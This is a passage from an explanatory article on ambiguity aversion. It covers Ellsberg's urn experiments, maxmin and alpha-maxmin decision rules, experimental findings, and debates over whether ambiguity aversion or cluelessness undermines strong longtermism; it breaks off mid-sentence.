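# Ambiguity aversion: Ellsberg's paradox in longtermist and infra-Bayesian decision theory

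## Ellsberg's urns and the decision rules that fit them

Ambiguity aversion is a preference, other things being equal, for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones. Someone who will bet on a fair coin, but not at the same stakes on a tennis match between two strangers, may be ambiguity averse. Economists have studied the preference since 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, described a few bets on coloured balls. Many careful people make choices in these bets that conflict with the standard theory of rational choice. Philosophers now argue over whether the same preference should change how much the far future counts in present decisions, and some AI alignment researchers have built a version of it into a theory of learning agents.

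The standard theory is expected utility theory. An agent has a *credence* (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) in each way the world might be, and a utility for each outcome. The expected utility of an option is its average utility, weighted by those credences:

EU_p(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s))

Here f is the option, s runs over the possible states of the world, p(s) is the agent's credence in s, and u(f(s)) is the utility of what f yields in s. The agent picks the option with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944, for gambles with stated probabilities. Ten years later the statistician Leonard Savage extended it to choices without stated probabilities, as Moscati and Zappia (2024) recount in *Between Worlds*. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey seven postulates acts as though she had a single definite credence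 in each event and maximised expected utility with those credences. On this view, an agent with thin evidence still settles on a number and uses it exactly as she would use the odds on a die.

In a 1921 book, the economist Frank Knight separated *risk*, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty that nobody can measure. The second kind is now usually called Knightian uncertainty or *ambiguity*, meaning that the evidence does not fix the probabilities. In another book published that year, John Maynard Keynes compared an urn of known composition with one of unknown composition. He held that the probability of drawing white is one half for both, but that the argument for that figure has more "weight" when someone knows the contents. Savage could have accepted all of this. Hill (2018) points out in the survey *Decision under Uncertainty* that Keynes's remark is about belief, and that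 a Bayesian has several ways to represent the difference between the urns. Ellsberg turned that difference into one in what people choose.

### Two urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns, each holding 100 balls. One holds exactly 50 red and 50 black. The other holds red and black in an unknown proportion, with anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn and nothing otherwise.

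Within either urn, people typically do not care which colour they bet on. But most would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and the same is true of black. Let p be such a person's credence that the ball from the unknown urn is red. If she maximises expected utility, her choice about red implies p < 0.5, while her choice about black implies 1 − p < 0.5, and so p > 0.5. No value of p satisfies both. Pessimism about the unknown urn cannot explain her choices, because any credence that makes red unlikely makes black likely. A small minority prefers the unknown urn for both colours, which leads to the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed.

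Knight had considered the same comparison and thought that someone who didn't know the proportions would have to act as if the chances were equal. Ellsberg found many people who didn't feel they had to. When they imagined having drawn one red ball and one black ball from the unknown urn, they were somewhat less reluctant to bet on it but mostly still preferred the known urn.

### Three colours and the sure-thing principle

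A single-urn experiment tests Savage's postulates more directly. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow".

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
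| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

The most common choices are red over black, and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". The first implies p(red) > p(black). The second implies p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow), and therefore p(black) > p(red).

Savage called this cancelling the sure-thing principle (his second postulate, P2). It says that a preference between two options must not depend on what they pay in states where they pay the same. If the ball is yellow, the bets on red and on black both pay $0, and the bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" both pay $100. The two choices are otherwise identical, so whoever takes red in the first should take "red or yellow" in the second. The usual argument for the principle is that if the ball is yellow, the choice makes no difference, and if it is not, the agent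 faces the same decision between red and black both times. The yellow payoff therefore seems to give her no reason to switch.

The typical chooser can reply that changing the payoff on yellow changes how much she knows about her chances. When yellow pays $0, red is the bet with a known chance of winning, one in three. When yellow pays $100, the bet with a known chance is "black or yellow", which wins on exactly 60 of the 90 balls. She doesn't know how many balls are black or how many are yellow, but she knows their total. The case-by-case argument leaves this out because it considers black and yellow separately. Savage's defenders and critics disagree mainly about whether she is entitled to care about that.

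Hill shows that the two-urn choices break the same principle, though less visibly. In Hill's version, each ball is black or white. Suppose someone draws a ball from each urn. A bet on black from the known urn and a bet on black from the unknown urn pay the same whenever the two balls match, so only mismatches should matter. In a mismatch, a bet on black from the known urn wins exactly when a bet on white from the unknown urn wins. Someone who follows the principle and prefers the known urn for black must therefore prefer the unknown urn for white.

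A defender of the theory can still call the choices mistakes, like errors in arithmetic. Ellsberg looked for people who would keep their answers after seeing the conflict, and tried the bets on leading theorists of the day. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu obeyed the axioms. Howard Raiffa was tempted to break them, but felt guilty and went back to further analysis. Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey broke them cheerfully, and Savage still broke them when Ellsberg last asked. This informal poll gives little evidence of how common such choices are, but it is evidence against the idea that only confused people make them.

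### Why this is not risk aversion

Diminishing utility of money cannot explain the urn choices, because every bet has the same two prizes, $100 and $0. In the textbook explanation of risk aversion, a person prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. But if the utility of $100 is set at 1 and that of $0 at 0, the expected utility of each urn bet equals its probability of winning, however quickly the utility of extra dollars declines.

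People who pick the known urn often describe it as ordinary caution all the same, and telling them about Savage's axioms rarely moves them. Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, meets them on their own ground. Suppose that they like a high average payoff and dislike variance. Does the unknown urn have more variance? Let Y be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and let the chance of winning, P, be itself uncertain, with mean μ. The total variance is the average variance for a given P, plus the variance that comes from not knowing P:

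Var(Y) = E[P(1 − P)] + Var(P) = (μ − E[P²]) + (E[P²] − μ²) = μ(1 − μ)

The spread of beliefs about P does not affect the variance of a single win-or-lose bet. If P is certain to be 0.5, the variance is 0.25. If P is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the variance is 0.16 within each case, and the difference between the cases adds 0.09, which again gives 0.25. A single bet on the unknown urn therefore has the same variance as one on the known urn, and Whelan concludes that rational dislike of variance cannot explain Ellsberg's pattern.

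Whelan speculates that variance still plays a role, though a smaller one. For most continuous quantities, doubt about a parameter increases the variance, and people may assume the same about bets where it is false. Some of what experimenters record as ambiguity aversion could then be a miscalculation of risk.

The algebra is right, but it covers only one draw. Over two draws with replacement from the same urn, the number of wins has a variance of 0.68 if the chance of winning is 0.2 or 0.8, against 0.50 for the known urn, because both draws share the same unknown chance. The calculation also assumes that the bettor has a probability distribution over the urn's contents, and a defender of the Ellsberg choices denies that the evidence supplies one. Whelan has therefore ruled out defending the choices as ordinary prudence about risk, but has left open whether ambiguity is itself a good reason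 for them.

### Credal sets, maxmin and alpha-maxmin

Perhaps it takes several numbers to represent what a person believes about the unknown urn. A *credal set*, which philosophers also call a representor, is a set C of probability functions that represents one agent's imprecise belief. For the unknown urn, C might contain a function for every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6. A Bayesian is a special case, an agent whose credal set contains only one function.

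A set of probabilities gives each option a range of expected utilities, so the agent also needs a rule for choosing. *Maxmin expected utility* scores each option by its lowest expected utility across the set and picks the highest score:

V(f) = min over p in C of EU_p(f)

This rule fits both of Ellsberg's problems. If the probability of black in the three-colour urn ranges from 0 to 2/3, red scores 1/3 and black 0, while "black or yellow" scores 2/3 and "red or yellow" 1/3.

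In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper published in final form in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the axioms behind the rule. They proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the formula above represents them for some utility function and some closed, convex credal set. Most of the axioms are familiar from expected utility theory, including the requirement that the ranking of options be complete and transitive, but those about mixtures of options differ. Under the ordinary independence axiom, which plays the role of the sure-thing principle in their framework, mixing two options with any third one does not change their ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same value in every state. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion: if a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture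 of them is at least as good as either.

A coin shows why someone might accept that. With the set from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet on red from the unknown urn scores 0.4, and so does a bet on black. Now let a fair coin decide which colour to bet on. The chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, so the mixture scores 0.5. The two bets hedge each other. (Ellsberg's questions fixed the colour in advance, which kept people from using this trick.)

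Maxmin can look absurdly cautious. If the credal set contains everything compatible with the evidence, the probability of black in the unknown urn runs from 0 to 1, and maxmin values a bet on black at 0. The agent would rather bet on black from an urn known to hold one black ball and 99 white. Hill reports the natural reply that a person's set may be narrower than the evidence alone allows. But it may be narrower because she has extra beliefs about how people fill urns, or just because she minds ambiguity less. For two maxmin agents with the same utilities, one is more averse to uncertainty exactly when her set contains the other's, so the set seems to mix belief with taste. This matters if, say, climate scientists are to supply the probabilities and the public is to supply the values.

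Ellsberg's own rule was less pessimistic. The agent scores each option by adding ρ times its expected utility under her best-guess distribution to (1 − ρ) times its lowest expected utility under any distribution she considers reasonable, where ρ is her confidence in the guess. With a prize worth 6 units and ρ at one quarter, red scores 2 and black 0.5, while "black or yellow" scores 4 and "red or yellow" 2.5. If ρ rises to three quarters, black scores 1.5 and "red or yellow" 3.5, so her preference for red and for "black or yellow" weakens as her confidence grows. Moscati and Zappia suggest that the rule was never widely adopted because it lacked an axiomatic basis.

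*Alpha-maxmin* lets in the best case as well as the worst:

V(f) = α · min over p in C of EU_p(f) + (1 − α) · max over p in C of EU_p(f)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, falls on the worst case, and α = 1 gives maxmin back. Take the two urns again, with a win worth 1 and the set from 0.4 to 0.6. The known urn scores 0.5. The unknown urn scores

0.4α + 0.6(1 − α) = 0.6 − 0.2α

whichever colour the bet is on. The known urn therefore wins when α is above 0.5, the two tie at exactly 0.5, and below that the agent prefers the unknown urn. The formula also gives a price for avoiding ambiguity. At α = 0.75 the unknown urn scores 0.45, so the agent would still choose the known urn if it had only 46 balls of her colour, and would switch at 44. Ellsberg saw behaviour of this kind: many people stuck with the known urn at 49 to 51, and gave it up once the odds got bad enough. Unfortunately a pure maxmin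 agent with a set from 0.45 to 0.55 scores the unknown urn at 0.45 too. These bets alone cannot separate a wide set and a moderate attitude from a narrow set and a severe one.

Other theorists keep the credal set but don't require a complete ranking of options. One such rule, *maximality*, permits an option unless a single alternative has higher expected utility under every probability distribution in the set.

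### How common the preference is

Ellsberg did not run a controlled experiment, but other researchers have since run hundreds. Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets surveyed 39 of them in 2015 and found that, on average, slightly more than half of subjects were classified as ambiguity averse, a smaller majority than one would expect from the paradox's reputation.

Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, tested 501 people, each in a single version of the task. Participants picked a personal colour before hearing anything about the experiment, so nobody could rig the bag against them. They then chose between a bag with a known share of winning chips and a bag of 100 chips in unknown colours. The natural estimate of the chance of winning from the second bag was 50 per cent with two possible colours and 10 per cent with ten. Afterwards, a list of nine choices measured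 how strong each preference was.

| Outcome at stake | Participants | Chose the unknown bag | Near neutral on the finer measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win €20, 50% chance | 72 | 38.9% | 62.9% |
| Lose €20, 50% chance | 73 | 47.9% | 77.5% |
| Win €20, 10% chance | 71 | 57.7% | 70.2% |
| Lose €20, 10% chance | 73 | 63.0% | 66.7% |

Participants tended to prefer the known bag only in the classic case, a gain at even odds, where 61 per cent chose it. Even in that case most people were close to indifferent, although the "near neutral" group may include some with a mild aversion. The median participant valued the unknown bag the same as a known chance of 48 per cent. For a long-shot gain the median equivalent was 12 per cent, above the natural estimate of 10, which means a slight preference for ambiguity. Kocher and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's attitudes to ambiguity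 and to risk, as one would expect if the two are distinct.

Maxmin cannot produce that taste for long shots, because if the agent treats ten colours alike, the worst case for any of them is at most 10 per cent. Alpha-maxmin can produce it. With α = 0.6, a set from 0.4 to 0.6 gives the two-colour bet a score of 0.48, and a set from 0 to 0.3 gives the ten-colour bet 0.12. These sets were chosen to match the medians, so the example illustrates the rule but does not test it. Losses are harder to explain with alpha-maxmin. With α still at 0.6, the agent should avoid the unknown bag when she faces an even chance of losing €20, yet the participants who were clearly not neutral about that bet leaned towards the unknown bag.

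Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, found only weak ambiguity aversion even in an Ellsberg-style experiment. They used decks of red, black and white cards in laboratories at Harvard and University College London, and varied the share of red to find where each person became indifferent between red and black, and between "not red" and "not black". An agent who obeys the sure-thing principle has the same indifference point in both comparisons. The assumption that people treat black and white as equally likely predicted the answers better than maxmin or a weighted rule like alpha-maxmin. A statistical model with no ambiguity aversion was rejected at the 10 per cent level but not at 5 per cent, and the version that fitted well included only modest ambiguity aversion.

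Trust in the experimenters may explain part of the difference from earlier results. Participants in this study watched a demonstration in which the experimenters counted out the cards and shuffled them by machine. Binmore and colleagues cite earlier work in which people avoided ambiguity significantly more after being reminded that experimenters can deceive. Someone who suspects a rigged deck is treating the experimenter as an opponent, so her caution is little evidence of how she would choose if she trusted the experimenter and simply didn't know the odds.

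Outside the laboratory, Anantanasuwong, Kouwenberg and colleagues, in *Ambiguity Attitudes About Investments*, asked a representative sample of investors questions with real money at stake about a familiar company's shares, a local stock index, a foreign stock index and a cryptocurrency. On average across the four investments, about 60 per cent of investors were ambiguity averse, and the rest were neutral or ambiguity seeking. Investors who were averse to ambiguity about one asset tended to be averse about the others, but how much ambiguity they perceived depended on the asset. This is some evidence that a person's attitude to ambiguity is stable and separate from how imprecise their beliefs are.

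## Does ambiguity aversion undermine strong longtermism?

Strong longtermism is the thesis that in the most important decisions today, the best option depends mostly on effects on the far future. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) makes this precise with two conditions. In those decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and it does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future starts about a century from now. The decisions are how a society or person spends money when any cause is open to them, and which career a person chooses. A version of the paper appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025).

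Their benchmark for near-term good is distributing insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They suggest that $1 billion carefully spent on the safety of advanced AI, one of the options they compare with bednets, has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe. The smallest future population they tabulate is 100 trillion lives. A one-in-100,000 chance of saving that many is worth a billion lives in expectation, or 100 lives per $100, which is 4,000 times the figure for bednets.

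Researchers have evaluated what bednets do, while the one-in-100,000 figure is a judgement that nobody can check by experiment. Someone who prefers Ellsberg's known urn might therefore prefer bednets, even if their expected value is much lower. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this donor is averse to the wrong ambiguity, and that ambiguity aversion is irrational anyway.

### Ambiguity about the world and about one's own effect

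Greaves and MacAskill distinguish *world-level ambiguity aversion*, which is aversion to ambiguity about how good the world will be overall, from *difference-level ambiguity aversion*, which is aversion to ambiguity about how much one's own action improves it. They illustrate the distinction with a variation on Ellsberg's urns. Someone already stands to win $100 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red, and she can add a $100 bet on black from either urn. If she bets on black from the unknown urn, she wins exactly one of her two bets and ends up with $100 whatever the urn's mix of colours. If she bets on black from the known urn, her expected total is $50 plus $100 times the chance of red from the unknown urn. If that chance could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, her expected total could be as low as $90.

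If she applies maxmin to her total, she therefore picks the unknown urn. If she applies it to what the new bet adds, she picks the known urn, because that bet adds $50 in expectation, while the other might add only $40.

Ambiguity aversion favours bednets over a project to reduce extinction risk if it applies to the difference a donation makes, because the effect of bednets is well measured and the project's effect is not. Greaves and MacAskill think that an altruist should care instead about the total value of the outcome. That total is already highly ambiguous without the project, since published estimates of extinction risk run from about 1 per cent to 50 per cent. They see no reason to think that funding pandemic preparedness, for example, adds to that ambiguity.

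Whether they are right depends on how a project's effect relates to the risk it addresses. As an invented example, suppose a donor's credal set contains every extinction risk from 1 to 50 per cent, so the worst-case chance of survival without the project is 50 per cent.

| What the project does to the risk | Worst-case survival with the project | Smallest difference it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by a hundredth of itself | 50.5% | +0.01 points |
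| Cuts it by 0.01 to 0.5 points, however high it is | 50.01% | +0.01 points |
| Cuts or raises it by a hundredth of itself | 49.5% | −0.5 points |

If the project cuts the risk by 1% of its initial level, the reply works very well. The project could raise the chance of survival by anything from 0.01 to 0.5 percentage points, and the gain is largest where the risk is highest, so world-level aversion makes the project look better. Under alpha-maxmin, the rule that mixes worst and best cases, a donor who weights the two cases equally values the project at 0.255 points at both levels. As the weight on the worst case rises to 1, the world-level value rises to 0.5 points and the difference-level value falls to 0.01.

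Most of that advantage disappears if the size of the cut is unrelated to the level of risk. The worst case then combines the highest risk with the smallest cut, and the project has the same value under both kinds of aversion. So the reply works only if the world is already ambiguous and the project does most of its good in the cases that would otherwise be worst.

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, seems to reach the opposite verdict from Greaves and MacAskill, and the same point explains why. She compares a health programme that reliably adds 1 unit of utility with "existential insurance", such as a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons. The insurance lowers the probability of an event 100 units worse than normal by about 0.01, so it also adds 1 unit on average, but the size of the reduction is ambiguous. If it could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015,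 the expected gain ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 units, and a maxmin donor prefers the health programme.

Buchak applies the rule to total good, so her donor is not simply attached to making a difference. In her model, though, the status quo has a single expected utility and only the project's effect is ambiguous. The status quo therefore adds the same constant to every option, so aversion to ambiguity about total good ranks the options the same way as aversion to ambiguity about the difference made. She also finds that, at equal expected utility, only ambiguity aversion can put the health programme ahead of both existential insurance and long shots at a hugely better future. A risk-averse donor prefers the insurance to the health programme, so a donor averse to both risk and ambiguity could prefer either.

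The assumption of equal expected utility matters a great deal. In the illustration, even a gain of 0.01 percentage points means a one-in-10,000 chance of saving at least 100 trillion lives, or ten billion lives in expectation. Saving that many with bednets would cost about $40 trillion. Ambiguity aversion of either kind therefore favours bednets only if the donor's credal set includes probability functions on which the project does almost nothing or does harm. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that a reasonable set would include such functions.

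Harm is the more serious possibility. If the project might raise the risk by a hundredth of itself, worst-case survival falls to 49.5 per cent, and world-level maxmin prefers leaving the money unspent. The donor needn't think harm likely on balance. If the possible cut and the possible rise are the same size, a single function in the set that makes the rise more likely than the cut is enough to push the worst case below 50 per cent. So the first reply seems to succeed for projects that are very unlikely to backfire, and to fail for those whose direction of effect is itself in doubt. (The illustration also takes survival to be good. For someone who gives weight to futures worse than extinction, the worst case may be one in which humanity survives.)

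### What is wrong with wanting to make a difference?

A donor might answer that she does care about her own effect, and ask why she shouldn't. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that such a preference can't be pure benevolence, which they define as preferring one option to another exactly when it is better. They measure the difference an agent makes by comparing the outcome of her action with that of doing nothing.

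One of their examples concerns an election between two parties with similar but ambiguous prospects. Before the vote, a campaigner can build relationships with either party or both, and afterwards she can do good in proportion to how close she is to the winner. To use invented numbers, suppose that putting all her effort into the winner yields 10 units of welfare, putting in half yields 5, and each party's chance of winning is between 40 and 60 per cent. Focusing on one party then has an expected yield of 4 to 6, while splitting her effort equally yields 5 for certain. Under difference-level maxmin, she should split her effort.

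Now suppose that, without her help, the country would be at 80 units under one party and 100 under the other. The lowest expected total is 94 if she courts only the worse party, 93 if she courts both and 92 if she courts only the better one. Under world-level maxmin, she therefore courts only the worse party, because that is where the country most needs her influence. Greaves and colleagues reach the same conclusion without numbers. They argue that the usual case for spreading one's efforts assumes aversion to ambiguity about one's own effect.

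Buchak nevertheless defends splitting donations for someone who cares only about total good. Her donor has $200 for two charities, and each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity is effective and 1 if it isn't. Each charity's chance of being effective could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, but the two chances always add up to 1, perhaps because the charities rely on opposing scientific theories. Giving everything to one charity has an expected value somewhere between 2.5 and 3.5. Splitting the money has an expected value of exactly 3, so it is better under maxmin. If both chances could be at their lowest together, the split could be worth as little as 2.5 and would no longer be better under maxmin. An ambiguity-neutral donor never strictly prefers the split in this set-up.

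This is a world-level argument, but it assumes what Buchak calls a flat status quo, one with no risk or ambiguity. On that assumption, a more predictable difference also means a more predictable world. Buchak accepts that the advice can change in other cases. If one charity offsets an ambiguity already present in the world, an ambiguity-averse donor may do better to give it everything. If other people have already given heavily to one charity, the donor should give to the other. That situation seems more realistic for a small donor among many.

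Greaves and colleagues' main objection to difference-level aversion concerns its effects when several people have it. Someone will draw one ball from each of Ellsberg's urns. Two donors each choose an urn to bet on. The first wins if the ball from her urn is black, and the second wins if the ball from his urn is red. A winning bet on the known urn saves 10 lives. A winning bet on the unknown urn does slightly more good, say the equivalent of saving 10.5 lives. If both donors choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins, so they are certain to do more good if both choose the unknown urn than if both choose the known one.

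Difference-level aversion prevents them from reaching that outcome. With credences between 0.4 and 0.6 and a weight of 0.75 on the worst case, each donor values her own bet on the unknown urn at about 4.7 lives and on the known urn at 5. The other donor's choice doesn't affect this comparison, so both choose the known urn, and together they do less good than they could have guaranteed. Greaves and colleagues call this strong collective defeat of goodness, meaning that even when the members of a group share beliefs, every stable pattern of choices does less good in some states, and more in none, than another pattern available to them.

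World-level donors avoid the strong form of the problem, because once one of them bets on the unknown urn, the other removes the ambiguity by betting on it too. They may still have to coordinate to reach the better outcome. With the same numbers, a donor who expects the other to choose the known urn will choose it too, because switching alone would make the total ambiguous.

It is less clear how much this counts against a donor who prefers bednets. The two bets cancel each other's ambiguity perfectly, but extinction projects may not. If a hundred of them all depend on the same unknown fact about how dangerous a technology is, funding all hundred leaves that ambiguity in place. So the example shows that difference-level aversion can make a group of altruists do worse by their own standards, but not that donors to bednets are doing so. Greaves and colleagues also show that an agent averse to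 risk in the difference she makes can choose an option that gives the world a worse spread of outcomes. They found no counterpart of this result for ambiguity aversion, which need not lead to such choices. Nor do they call difference-making preferences immoral, since someone may have motives other than benevolence, such as wanting her life to be more meaningful.

Comparing each option with doing nothing raises a further problem. In *Better difference-making views*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, St Jules (2024) objects that a consequentialist has no reason to treat one option as the default. St Jules is mainly concerned with risk aversion, but thinks that some of the objections carry over to ambiguity. Almost any intervention could backfire, and any act might set off or prevent a distant tornado. Doing nothing, compared with itself, makes a difference of exactly zero, so a strict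 difference-level maxmin donor will do nothing whenever each alternative might do net harm on some probability function in her credal set.

This is a problem for the original objection, because bednets also have long-run effects. They change who lives, how populations grow and what later generations do, and Greaves and colleagues say that the ambiguity about these effects may be at least as great as for projects to reduce extinction risk. Bednets look unambiguous only if the donor ignores these effects. If she counts them, difference-level aversion may imply that she should keep her money.

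St Jules would rather repair difference-making views than abandon them. One repair measures the difference in both directions, treating each option in turn as the default. Another lines up the outcomes of two options from worst to best before comparing them, so that it no longer matters in which state the tornado occurs under each option. A third compares every option with a random choice among the available options. A drawback of many of the repairs is that the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. Some also favour long shots more strongly than plain expected value does, which would help longtermism.

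### Is ambiguity aversion irrational?

Greaves and MacAskill's second reply is that ambiguity aversion is irrational, which would answer the objection whichever kind of aversion the donor has. They side with what they call a fairly widespread consensus and add no argument of their own. They cite a 2009 survey by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein for the case against ambiguity aversion, and Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve (2018) and Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley (2019) for its defence.

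Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that theorists were wrong to rebuild decision theory around Ellsberg's choices. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet on unknown odds often knows more than the person taking it, or can rig it, so refusing such bets is a sensible habit. On their account, people misapply this habit in laboratories where nobody is cheating. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also argue that agents who really had ambiguity-averse preferences would abandon their own plans or refuse free information.

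The first part of this fits the experimental evidence that people avoid ambiguity more when reminded that experimenters can deceive. It also suggests that the donor who distrusts extinction projects may suspect enthusiasts of inflating their estimates. She may be right, but then she should lower her credence that the projects work, which an expected utility maximiser can also do. Explaining why people make a choice doesn't by itself prove the choice wrong, and some people keep their Ellsberg preferences even when they don't suspect a trick.

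Defenders usually begin with the evidence. In *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, Galeazzi and Rich (2026) give the example of someone about to hand over money in a black-market deal. One friend says the seller delivers half the time, another says 90 per cent, and both have long experience. Nothing favours either figure or the midpoint, so a belief that covers the whole range from 50 to 90 per cent seems to fit the evidence better than a precise 70 per cent. This supports having a credal set, but it doesn't yet show that the buyer should give extra weight to the low end.

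Rowe and Voorhoeve take that further step in *Egalitarianism under Severe Uncertainty*. They hold that decision-makers who cannot assign precise probabilities, as with a new medical treatment, may permissibly be cautious and give something up to avoid the uncertainty. They do not claim that such caution is required, so a donor may still be ambiguity-neutral. Their view would still block Greaves and MacAskill's second reply, which depends on the cautious donor making a mistake.

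Stefánsson and Bradley offer a more unusual defence in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, where they let people care about chances themselves as well as what the chances lead to. Buchak describes their view as making risk and ambiguity part of the consequences. Suppose someone values a chance of winning at its square root. A bet on the known urn gives her a 50 per cent chance for certain, which is worth 0.71 to her. If the unknown urn is equally likely to give her a 20 or an 80 per cent chance, a bet on it is worth 0.67 on average. She prefers the known urn whichever colour she bets on, because a given increase in her chance matters more to her when that chance is low. She has this preference even though she has precise credences and maximises an expectation.

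Ellsberg's choices are coherent if outcomes include whether the person had well-defined chances, as well as the money she receives. Two outcomes that pay the same can then differ in value to her, so the sure-thing principle no longer rules her choices out. This defence seems strongest for someone choosing for herself. An altruist who accepts fewer expected lives saved in exchange for well-defined chances needs a further reason why those chances are worth the lives.

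Another way to judge ambiguity aversion is by how well agents who have it do. Galeazzi and Rich placed simulated agents on a grid and gave them randomly generated decisions and games, with payoffs that stood for reproductive fitness. Some agents maximised expected utility. Others used credal sets and chose by maxmin or by one of two rules that minimise worst-case regret. An altruistic type maximised the expected sum of everyone's payoffs, and a random type served as a control. The agents with credal sets could survive natural selection. They did better in games than in solitary decisions, and they could do far better than expected utility maximisers when games rewarded coordination. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences* (Sadowski and Sarver, 2026) finds that selection favours agents who stick to their plans after receiving news, which suggests that an agent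 can be sensitive to ambiguity without abandoning its plans.

The simulations make it harder to dismiss ambiguity-sensitive choice as a defect that always leaves an agent worse off. They give less support to the donor who prefers bednets. The successful types include regret minimisers as well as maxmin agents, and their success consists in raising their own fitness rather than doing good. Their advantage is also greatest when other agents respond to them. An asteroid or a natural pandemic does not respond to a donor's strategy, so her choice is closer to the solitary decisions, where credal sets helped least.

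## Imprecise credences and cluelessness about the far future

A donor with no aversion to ambiguity may still doubt that longtermist projects are the best use of her money. She may have no adequate basis for judging which of two donations has the better total consequences, a predicament philosophers call *cluelessness*. This doubt doesn't depend on a preference for known odds, so proving ambiguity aversion irrational would not remove it.

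### Simple and complex cluelessness

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that people who judge actions by all their consequences almost never know what those consequences are. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) illustrates the problem with Johann Kühberger, a cathedral musician who reportedly said that as a boy he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. Anyone whose earlier choices affected whether Kühberger was born also contributed to Hitler's survival, and none of them could have foreseen it.

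Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that much of this ignorance is harmless. Going shopping today instead of tomorrow may change who meets whom, and so which people are born for centuries afterwards. But the shopper has no more reason to think that going today will lead to a future tyrant's birth than that going tomorrow will. The unforeseeable effects plausibly cancel in expectation, so the choice can be based on the foreseeable ones. Greaves calls such cases *simple cluelessness*.

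*Complex cluelessness* arises when someone has reasons to think that one action's indirect effects will tend to be better than another's, other reasons to think that they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh them. In Greaves's example, bednets prevent child deaths, which may increase the population, but parents may also choose to have fewer children. Some studies find that lower fertility fully offsets the lives saved, while others find only a partial offset. A larger population might produce more inventions, or it might put more strain on the environment. These reasons are specific to bednets, so they don't cancel out by symmetry.

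A credal set can represent this state of mind. For each probability function p in the set, let

D(p) = EU_p(bednets) − EU_p(the alternative)

In complex cluelessness, D is positive on some members of the set and negative on others. If these are the only two options, maximality permits either, because neither beats the other on every member.

### Bednets or a wish

Mogensen applies this to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. The average wish costs about $7,500, more than the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated at the time that it cost to save a young child's life with bednets. Peter Singer had used this comparison to argue that people who want to do the most good should not fund wishes. Mogensen agrees that saving a life is better than granting a wish if all other effects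 are equal, but doubts that they are equal.

The argument starts from the longtermist premise that, on any reasonable probability function, nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their long-run effects. If 100 trillion future lives are at stake, a change of one in 100 trillion in the chance of extinction matters as much as the life of one child. Bednets affect population, economic growth and the environment, so they presumably change that chance slightly, but nobody knows in which direction. Mogensen infers that a rational donor's credal set will include at least one probability function on which granting the wish does more good. If maximality is correct, the donor may then give to either charity.

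The weakest point in Mogensen's argument is how wide the credal set should be. The set should not always cover every chance that the evidence leaves open, as a counterexample that Mogensen cites from James Joyce shows. Someone draws a coin from an urn in which every coin biased towards heads is matched by one equally biased towards tails. The coin could have any bias, yet the right credence in heads is exactly one half. There is no agreed rule for how wide the set should be, so Mogensen appeals to intuition and puts the burden of proof on those who think the set is narrower.

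Mogensen claims only that nobody can rule maximality out, not that it is correct. Its main attraction is that it doesn't require a preference where the agent's beliefs support none. But it permits her to pass up a guaranteed gain, as an example from Adam Elga shows. One bet pays $15 if some claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, while a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees $5. If her credence in the claim runs from 0.1 to 0.8, the first bet has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and the second between −$7.50 and $10. Maximality permits her to refuse each in turn, even if she knows that both are coming. A maxmin agent who plans ahead takes both.

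Switching to projects aimed at the far future doesn't obviously help. Their results are too far off to observe, so Mogensen expects that maximality will not require donors to fund them either. He is still inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual rankings of causes are right, but he lacks a decision theory that takes the long term seriously and supports those rankings without understating the uncertainty. His argument therefore threatens the practical advice that longtermists draw from the claim that far-future effects matter most, but not the claim itself.

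### Unranked options and small improvements

An ambiguity-averse donor and a clueless one may have the same credal set and still differ in what they do with it. Suppose that Grant A saves 10 lives, while Grant B has an expected effect of anywhere from −5 to 40 lives, depending on the member of the set. Maxmin compares 10 with −5 and picks A. Alpha-maxmin gives B a score of
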